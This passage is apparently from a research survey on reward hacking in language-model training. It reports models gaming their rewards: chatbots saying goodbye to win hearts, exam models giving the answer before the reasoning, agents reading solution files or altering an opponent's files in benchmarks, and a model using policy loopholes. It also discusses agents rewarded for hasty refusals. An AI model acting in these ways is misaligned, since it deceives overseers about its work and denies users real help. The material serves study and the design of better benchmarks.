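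A simpler explanation is that the updates were so small that the policies barely moved towards their reward and had little opportunity to over-optimise it. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, was at least 300 times smaller in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. A KL penalty also kept each policy close to the one before it, although many small steps can still add up to a large change. Success rose by only 2.2 points on Llama and 3.3 on Phi, compared with 18 for Zhao and colleagues' word-by-word agent.

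The published results can't distinguish the effect of the starting model from that of the small updates, but longer training could. Developers could keep training LUSTER on the success reward and regularly test it with questions about parking or arrival times. If the strong starting model prevents narrow responses, LUSTER should keep answering these questions as its success rate rises. If it answers them less often, the small updates only postponed the problem. Repeating the test with the combined reward would show whether the simulated user's displeasure is enough to keep LUSTER answering.

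## Chat models trained on a heart reaction or a correct answer

LUSTER learned from the emotions of a simulated user, while researchers at Meta trained a chat model on the reactions of real users, who can attach a heart emoji to a reply they like. The chat model received up to 28 per cent more hearts, but it also began to say goodbye for no reason. When language models were trained to answer medical exam questions with a reward based on the final answer and its format, they learned to skip the reasoning or put it in the wrong place.

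### Predicting a heart

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users do this for about one reply in a thousand. They preferred hearts to other signals partly because hearts best predicted whether new users came back. New users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For the thumbs-up, the figure was 5 per cent.

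Users can't react to every draft a model writes in training, so Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the chance that a user would give a reply a heart. It learned from a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts. When tested on pairs of new replies, one with a heart and one without, it scored the hearted reply higher about 85 per cent of the time. Like LUSTER's critics, it receives the user's latest message, so it could learn to give low scores to replies that ignore the question, if users withhold hearts from them. But it was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

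### More hearts and more goodbyes

The researchers trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All three used a helpfulness reward model with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward model with a weight of 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version drafted four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward. It then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

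| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages with "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions | – | About half as many | About half as many |

The increases in hearts are statistically significant but small in absolute terms. At the highest weight, about 1,280 in a million replies received a heart, compared with 1,000 at baseline. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies became more cheerful without getting longer, which may be a real improvement for someone who wants company.

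Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 per cent, but these percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. The scoring model learned from pairs of replies, and in such models a score difference of 0.25 usually means people would prefer the higher-scoring reply about 56 per cent of the time.

In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. In another, the user types gibberish several times, and the chatbot says "Bye!" after each message.

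The researchers trace this habit to users often giving a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. A satisfied user has probably finished the conversation, so success leads to both the heart and the goodbye, but saying goodbye earlier doesn't make the conversation succeed. A follow-up question keeps the conversation open, which may be why the model asked fewer.

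The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28 per cent gain in hearts. About 2 in every 100 replies changed from ordinary messages to messages with "bye", and if this doubled their chance of a heart, total hearts would rise by about 2 per cent. The rest probably came from the warmer tone.

Han and colleagues found no repeated goodbyes in the model trained with a weight of 0.1, and they list it as free of visible reward hacking. But the share of its messages containing "bye" had almost tripled. Comparing how often a phrase appears before and after training can reveal a habit before anyone notices a striking example.

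The main problem here is that hearts are an incomplete measure of how useful a reply is. Errors in the reward model are not the main problem, because real users did give more hearts.

### Helpfulness as a constraint

Han and colleagues mixed the three objectives linearly, so a gain in hearts can make up for a loss of helpfulness. They propose training for hearts only on condition that the helpfulness score is high. The following invented scores for replies to "hello" illustrate the difference:

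| Reply | Helpfulness | Heart score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello! What can I do for you?" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| "Hello! So good to hear from you! What's on your mind?" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| "It was lovely chatting. Bye!" | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.15 |

The goodbye has the highest sum. If a reply needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.6, the warm greeting ranks first instead. A goodbye would still qualify after "thanks, that's all", because it would be helpful there. Han and colleagues left this kind of constraint for future work. In their training, each reward model scored replies to a separate set of prompts, so a constraint would also require a helpfulness score for every reply scored for heart reactions.

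A later Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), used such signals more cautiously. It relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators to improve characters for social chat. The team tried predicting hearts, but in the end used only predictions of a thumbs-up and of whether the user would continue the conversation, and only to select examples for supervised training. The annotators also marked phrases that recurred across conversations, which could catch constant goodbyes.

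*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour a shortcut affects and reward or penalise that behaviour separately.

### The right letter without the reasoning

Correct answers to exam questions are easier to define than user satisfaction. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions from medical board exams. The model had to write its reasoning in one marked block and the letter of its answer in another. The reward was 1 for a correct letter in a valid format, 0 for a wrong letter and −1 for an invalid format, regardless of the content of the reasoning.

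The model first learned the format and discussed the options. Later, it began the reasoning block with the answer and added a short explanation. It then reasoned before the block and put only its conclusion inside. Towards the end it mostly returned to the intended structure, though some shortcuts remained. When Zhang and colleagues penalised early answers, the model still gave them but worded them differently.

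Reasoning in the wrong place breaks the instructions, but a doctor can still read it. Giving the answer first is more troubling, because the explanation after it can't have helped the model choose. Despite these habits, the model was about 8 percentage points more accurate on health questions from outside its training data than a model trained by imitation on the same questions and answers.

### Penalties for two shortcuts

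Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, added a penalty for each of these shortcuts:

R = B − 0.5 · A − 0.3 · S.

B is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both the answer and the format are wrong. The published rule does not define B for a correct answer in the wrong format, which a shortcut can easily produce.

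A is the penalty for revealing the answer early. A separate network measures how closely the reasoning block resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". A equals this similarity if it exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. S is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning block.

Suppose the similarity is 0.8 and the format is otherwise right. A correct answer then gets a reward of 0.6 instead of 1, and a wrong one gets −0.4 instead of 0. Announcing the answer lowers the reward by 0.4 in both cases, so it raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of being correct by more than 40 percentage points. This penalty applies only when the detector detects the announcement. It might miss an early answer followed by a long explanation, because it compares the whole block with the stock phrases.

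Tarek and Beheshti trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 exam questions and 200 questions from a different health benchmark. In the results below, "hacking" is the share of responses with either shortcut.

| Model | Exam accuracy | Exam hacking | Health accuracy | Health hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
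| Llama, trained without penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama, trained with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen, original | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen, trained without penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen, trained with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

The penalties clearly reduced Qwen's shortcuts on both tests, with no loss of accuracy. The results for Llama are much weaker. Its hacking rate fell on the exam questions but rose on the health questions, and with 200 questions both changes could be due to chance. The original Llama used the fewest shortcuts on the exam questions, so the penalties at best removed some of the shortcuts that training had introduced.

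The hacking rate also relies on the same phrases and word counts as the penalties, so a model that learned to reword its early answers, as Zhang and colleagues' model did, would appear to have improved.

Other judges could reveal such evasion, but the published comparisons are inconclusive. Fifteen people made 150 judgements and reportedly chose the penalised Llama over the original more than five times as often as the reverse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the original had no further training. A preference that strong should also give a test statistic of at least 27, but the published figure is 13.36. Two language models rated responses too, but their scores for format and reward hacking barely correlated with each other.

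Tarek and Beheshti acknowledge that they covered only two shortcuts and used small models and small samples. Models that write out a diagnosis can take other shortcuts. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every case, much as LAVA added phone numbers, or gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. Its training method penalises contradictions and any diagnosis that matches most of a list of related but wrong ones.

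### Aiming at the human score

Penalties require developers to know the shortcut in advance. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, instead change the target of training. For a prompt x, they compare the reward of the model's text y with the reward of a human example h:

r = −(R(x, y) − R(x, h))².

If the human text scores 4, a generated text that also scores 4 gets a reward of 0, the maximum. Scores of 3 and 5 both get −1. The model doesn't have to copy the human's words, but it gains nothing by exceeding the human score, so there is less incentive to exploit the reward.

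Rita and colleagues tested the method on continuing Wikipedia articles, writing positive film reviews and summarising Reddit posts, but not on dialogue. For film reviews, a program that recognises positive sentiment gave the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty earned almost the maximum reward, but its text was very unnatural. The new method wrote reviews about as natural as a supervised model's, and more of its reviews were positive. A well-chosen KL penalty also worked, but finding the right weight took many training runs.

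The trained model matched human summaries only on the qualities that the researchers set targets for. Human summaries had an average reward of 4.14 and a length of 40 tokens. The model's summaries had a similar reward, 4.17, but were 138 tokens long. When Rita and colleagues added length as a second reward with its own human target, the summaries shrank to 39 tokens, with a reward of 4.23.

The method would barely help a booking agent that learns from the success check alone. If the clerk's dialogue passed, the target is 1, so a pass earns 0 and a failure earns −1, which is the ordinary success reward minus 1. If the clerk's dialogue failed, as about 18 per cent did in Zhao and colleagues' test, the agent would earn more by failing too. A graded measure, such as the number of placeholders in each reply, would be a better target. It could discourage long lists of phone numbers, though it still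 wouldn't show whether a reply answers the question.

The method also needs a human example for every prompt, and it reproduces any bias in how the reward scores those examples. Even a direct comparison with a human reply can fail if the measure is too coarse. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. A language model scored each attempt on its similarity to the real line and on whether it included all the same information. Scores rose throughout training, but the replies became long and overly accommodating. Human annotators never preferred them to the real lines, whereas they preferred the replies of a model trained by imitation 47 per cent of the time.

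### Measuring shortcuts by planting them

In all these cases, researchers had to discover the shortcut before they could measure its use. Newer benchmarks build known shortcuts into a task and record how often a model uses them.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents in *BAITBENCH* on writing programs that make predictions from tables of numbers. The agents tried to improve their score on a public test set that contained a shortcut, and the researchers then measured the same programs on hidden data without it. In one task, rows from the same source, such as one device, shared an offset that no other column could predict. The sources in the public test also appeared in the training data, so a program could look up the offset. This no longer helped on the hidden data because its sources were new.

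In another task, the training data contained near-copies of the test rows. In the third, the labels were random, so a program could score above 50 per cent only by luck or by cheating.

Two language models judged the runs and found reward hacking in 57.1 per cent of their decisions. The rate ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. The rate was 82.5 per cent on the task with shared sources, 72.5 per cent on the one with near-copies and 16.3 per cent on the one with coin flips. An explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

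The judges also counted programs that reached a shortcut through ordinary optimisation, so the headline figure does not measure intent. But in most runs that both judges classified as hacking, the agents showed awareness of the problem, for example by naming the shortcut or questioning the method. The tasks are synthetic, and the judges agreed least about the coin flips. A third judge from a model family not in the test gave a similar overall rate of 59.5 per cent.

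*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants shortcuts whose use a fixed rule can detect, so no judge is needed. Models play text games such as Wordle with access to a set of files, one of which may contain the solution and another of which may reveal a bug in the game. In two-player games, a model can find its opponent's instructions or add text to what the opponent sees. The program records a hack when the model opens the solution, exploits the bug, or reads or changes the opponent's files.

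Across 12 models, an average of 17.2 per cent of three-game series contained at least one hack. Bugs were the most common route, at 34.8 per cent. In separate experiments, most models hacked more as the games became harder, and instructions not to hack lowered the rate but did not eliminate it. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident.

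The rates depend heavily on the kind of shortcut. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average rate in the games, at 8.5 per cent, but its rate in BaitBench was 50 per cent. Both benchmarks test finished models, so someone would have to run them before and after reinforcement learning to show whether it caused the behaviour.

Developers of a booking agent would not need to plant a shortcut, because the MultiWOZ script already contains one. They could keep the test with one question for each slot out of training and use it as the hidden measure.

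## Customer-service agents scored by the final database

The MultiWOZ check searches an agent's replies for placeholders, whereas τ-bench, a test that the company Sierra released in 2024, mainly checks what the agent has done to a database. An agent asked to return a lamp therefore can't pass by reciting phone numbers. However, an agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks, and the check fails some solutions that help the customer. Both errors matter more now that researchers use the same kind of check as a reward.

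### How τ-bench decides success

A language model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions about who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for. The agent looks things up and makes changes through tools, which are small programs such as "cancel this reservation". It receives a written policy on which changes are allowed. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

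Each task specifies the correct sequence of changes and the database that should result, as *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes. At the end of the conversation, a program computes a short code, called a hash, from the final database and compares it with the code for the target. Some tasks also list strings that the agent's messages must contain, such as a price. The reward is

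R = D · C,

where D is 1 if the two databases match and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if every required string occurs in the agent's messages, or if the task requires none, and 0 otherwise.

Scoring by the final database is much stricter than the MultiWOZ check in one respect. The agent has to change the right order for the right customer, and it gets no reward if even one item or payment method is wrong.

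### One order, four ways to handle it

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) prints the instructions for a retail customer called Ivan Hernandez. He asks when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If he can't cancel a single item, he wants to cancel the whole order and get the refund on a gift card. If that isn't possible, he wants to keep the order.

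The shop's policy allows customers to cancel a whole order before it ships, but not individual items, and refunds go to the original payment method. Suppose the order hasn't shipped, Ivan paid by credit card, and the task has no required strings. The target database is then the same as the starting one.

| What the agent does | Final database | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the order's status, explains the refund rule and leaves the order alone | Unchanged | 1 |
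| Invents a delivery date and refuses to cancel, without giving a reason | Unchanged | 1 |
| Says nothing | Unchanged | 1 |
| Cancels the whole order and refunds the credit card | Changed | 0 |

The agent's answer to Ivan's question about the delivery counts towards the score only if the task's designers listed it as a required string. The policy also tells the agent to confirm the customer's identity, to get an explicit "yes" before each change and not to make anything up. An agent can break all three rules and still leave the database in the correct state. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses human labels to compare the built-in score with language-model judges and with checks made when the agent writes to the database. Such a check could detect a change that the customer never agreed to.

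The required strings can also be easy to produce. If the string is "4", a message about delivery in 14 days contains it, and so does a message saying that the answer is not 4.

### Passing without doing anything

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested two agents that had no skill. The first ended every task immediately and passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6 per cent of the retail tasks. In many airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. These tasks don't require the agent to say anything specific, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

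The second agent output all the data. It passed 40 per cent of the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of the retail tasks. The passes it gained over the silent agent came from tasks that required a trivial string or text straight from the database. This resembles the way LAVA adds phone numbers, but the second agent passed only one more airline task than the silent agent.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives results for language models on the same 50 airline tasks, all run with the same agent program. A selection appears here with the two trivial agents:

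| Agent | Airline tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% |
| Does nothing | 38% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 30% |
| o3, medium effort | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% |

Several models scored lower than an agent that does nothing, which passes 19 tasks. DeepSeek R1 passed only five, so it failed at least 14 of those 19. These models had not learned to pass tasks by doing nothing, so their low scores had another cause. The scores also depend on the agent program and the version of the tasks. GPT-4.1 passed 56 per cent of the airline tasks when Barres and colleagues tested it with their own program on a revised version.

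Zhu and colleagues describe the gap as overestimating performance by 38 per cent. That figure is better read as an upper limit on the overestimate, at least for the tasks an agent can pass by staying silent. An agent that looks up the ticket and explains why it can't give a refund deserves to pass those same tasks, but the score doesn't distinguish it from a silent one.

The benchmark measures reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent passes a task in all of k separate attempts. This measure favours the do-nothing agent even more than a single attempt does, because that agent's score stays at 38 per cent however often it repeats the tasks. An agent that passes each task with a probability of 0.7 scores only 24 per cent over four attempts, if the attempts are independent.

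### When a helpful solution counts as a failure

*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, describes the opposite error. The simulated airline doesn't allow changes to flights booked in basic economy, its cheapest class. A distressed customer asked for such a change, and the correct response in the benchmark's answer key was to refuse. But the policy let every customer change cabin, and customers in the other cabins could change flights, so Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer first and then moved the flights. The final database didn't match the target, so the task counted as a failure.

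Anthropic's system card for the model, a document about its abilities and safety, describes a second route, in which the model cancelled a basic economy booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this wasn't a "modification". An illustration that accompanied τ-bench in 2024 shows an agent refusing to change a basic economy flight and suggesting that the customer cancel and rebook. Cancelling and rebooking can therefore be correct in one task and wrong in another, depending partly on whether the policy allows that customer to cancel.

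The two documents also differ on whether the behaviour was legitimate. The launch post calls the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)", although it adds that similar moves in other contexts could count as reward hacking. The system card treats both routes as loopholes that follow the letter of the instructions but not their spirit. If the airline wrote its rule to sell more expensive tickets, it may want customers to pay for upgrades, but if it wanted to prevent changes by any route, the model broke the spirit of the rule. Anthropic found that the model stopped using these routes when the policy explicitly stated that the aim was to prevent every path to a change.

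This case differs from the booking agents' shortcuts because the model lost reward by helping the customer. Training on this score would teach the model to refuse. That would be an improvement only if the airline meant for such requests to be refused, which the database comparison can't determine.

Anthropic also wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks, which deals with the loopholes and several other faults, and reported results on both versions:

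| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are level on the original tasks, but Opus 4.5 leads by more than 10 points on the corrected ones. The corrections cover too many faults to tell how much of this difference comes from the loopholes, and Anthropic was correcting a test of its own models. A footnote in the system card also gives Opus 4.5's score on the original tasks as 67.9 per cent instead of 70.1. Anthropic advises against using the airline section to compare models.

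### Corrections and a different kind of check

Other groups found many mistakes in the airline tasks too. On the Princeton website that hosts the leaderboard, the *Benchmark* page for the original set lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known faults. The page for the 26 remaining tasks gives examples of what the curators removed. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required cancellations that the policy forbids, and some tasks involved dates that had already passed.

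Even with correct answer keys, the silent agent passes any task that calls for a refusal and has no required strings. In τ²-bench, the 2025 successor that Barres and colleagues describe, designers can address this by requiring the agent to use certain tools, such as the one that looks up a ticket, or by requiring a statement like "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue" to be true of the conversation. But these checks apply only to the tasks for which a designer has chosen them.

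τ²-bench also adds a third domain, telecom, in which the agent can't solve most problems without the customer's help. In one task, a customer's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent can read the customer's account but can't touch the phone, so it has to tell the customer what to check and what to do. The task succeeds if the phone is connected at the end. Barres and colleagues verified that each generated task stays unsolved until the agent and the customer complete every step of the solution.

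Here the final state depends on how well the agent communicates. When Barres and colleagues gave the agent control of the customer's phone as well, GPT-4.1's pass rate rose by 18 percentage points and that of the reasoning model o4-mini rose by 25. An agent that ignored the customer's replies would rarely get the phone working. But an agent could ignore a question unrelated to the repair, such as what the next bill will be, without failing the task.

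The telecom tasks may already be too easy for the strongest models. GPT-4.1 passed 34 per cent of them in the original tests. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 passed 98.2 per cent, with additions to the instructions for both the agent and the simulated customer.

Sierra has since applied a broad set of users' corrections to all three domains. *Τ bench*, on systems-analysis.ru, dates this version, τ³-bench, to March 2026 and says the benchmark's developers now mark the original τ-bench as outdated.

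### Training on the database check

Developers can easily turn the benchmark's score into a reward. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains agents on 80 retail tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the yes-or-no database check is the reward. The paper also uses 120 tasks from ToolWOZ, in which an agent books restaurants, hotels and trains. The researchers avoided the telecom domain because the simulated customer has tools there and could complete the task for the agent.

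The reward is noisy because simulated customers make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people read conversations and look for errors by the simulator, such as a request that contradicted its instructions. In the table, a critical error is one that prevents the agent from completing the task:

| Domain | Conversations | With any error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
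| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

An agent could therefore do everything right and still receive no reward in about one in eight airline or retail conversations. If the simulator makes the same error repeatedly, the agent can also learn to exploit it, as the negotiating agent did.

A common training method, GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards, as LUSTER's emotion reward compared drafts. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the agent handles a request for an impossible refund eight times. In six attempts it leaves the database alone and gets a reward of 1, and in two it wrongly issues the refund and gets 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and each failing one −1.73. A passing attempt gets the same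 advantage whether it gave a careful explanation or a curt refusal. If all eight attempts leave the database alone, every advantage is zero and training can't favour the explanation.

Whether an agent would profit from doing nothing depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose that, when it tries to help, it passes 20 per cent of the tasks that need a change and 50 per cent of those that don't. In the original airline tasks, where silence passes 38 per cent, trying to help earns

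0.62 × 0.2 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.31,

which is less than the 0.38 for silence. In the retail tasks, where silence passes only 6 per cent, trying to help earns about 0.22. A weak agent that can't tell the two kinds of task apart would therefore do better on the airline tasks by never changing anything, but not on the retail tasks. It is unlikely to fall completely silent, because a trained chat model almost always writes something. A hasty refusal is more likely, and it leaves the database just as untouched. As the agent gets better at making changes, this incentive disappears.

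Scoring individual turns doesn't necessarily help. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* describes a method that initially gave a small reward, such as 0.3, for looking something up. In a failed conversation, the negative advantage from the outcome could easily outweigh this reward. The researchers then adjusted each reward according to how well that kind of action separated successful conversations from failed ones. Lookups did not separate them, so their reward became 0, which concentrated the turn rewards on correct database changes.

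This makes sense for finding out which actions lead to a pass. But the agent gets no credit for looking up the ticket, either from the final database check or from the adjusted turn reward, even though the lookup separates an informed refusal from a lazy one. Answering the customer's question doesn't change the database either, so a message that does this is rewarded only if it contains a required string.

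Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, also found that the actions that change data matter most. They compared agents' actions with those in successful runs on τ-bench. Each additional deviation in a data-changing action cut the odds of success by up to 92 per cent in the airline tasks and 96 per cent in the retail tasks. A 92 per cent cut in the odds would lower an agent's chance of passing from 80 per cent to 24 per cent. Part of this result comes from the check, which compares databases and ignores most of what the agent writes to the customer, so the result doesn't show that the messages matter little to a real customer.

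### Measuring what training does to the conversation

The do-nothing agent shows that the check is easy to pass on some tasks. But Zhu and colleagues wrote it by hand, so it isn't evidence that any trained agent has learned to pass the check by doing nothing.

Comparing completion rates before and after training wouldn't show whether an agent's responses had narrowed. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which trains agents to use tools over several steps, reports completion rates for each τ²-bench domain. *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains agents in conversation with users, tests them on both τ-bench and τ²-bench. A higher completion rate on these tests could come with better service, but it could also come with more unexplained refusals or unanswered side questions.

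*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) splits the score for retail and airline tasks in two, which is more informative than a single score. The DB Rate covers the final database, and the Communicate Rate covers the information the agent had to convey. If training raised the DB Rate and lowered the Communicate Rate, the agent would be making better bookings while telling customers less. However, the Communicate Rate covers only the information the designers listed as essential.

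Small test sets are another difficulty. In one experiment, *Not Every User Says It All* uses 24 retail tasks for its final evaluation. With a single attempt at each task and a pass rate near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 20 percentage points either way. Repeated attempts reduce the noise within each task, but 24 tasks still can't represent everything customers ask.

Researchers could learn more from the same conversations by reporting the tasks that need no change separately from the rest. Two agents could each pass 30 of the 50 original airline tasks, or 60 per cent, with different results on the two groups. If one passes all 19 tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing and only 11 of the other 31, while the second passes 12 of the 19 and 18 of the 31, the first may be refusing too often. If an agent moved from the second pattern to the first during training,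 a person could read its refusals and check whether it had looked up the booking and told the customer why it refused.
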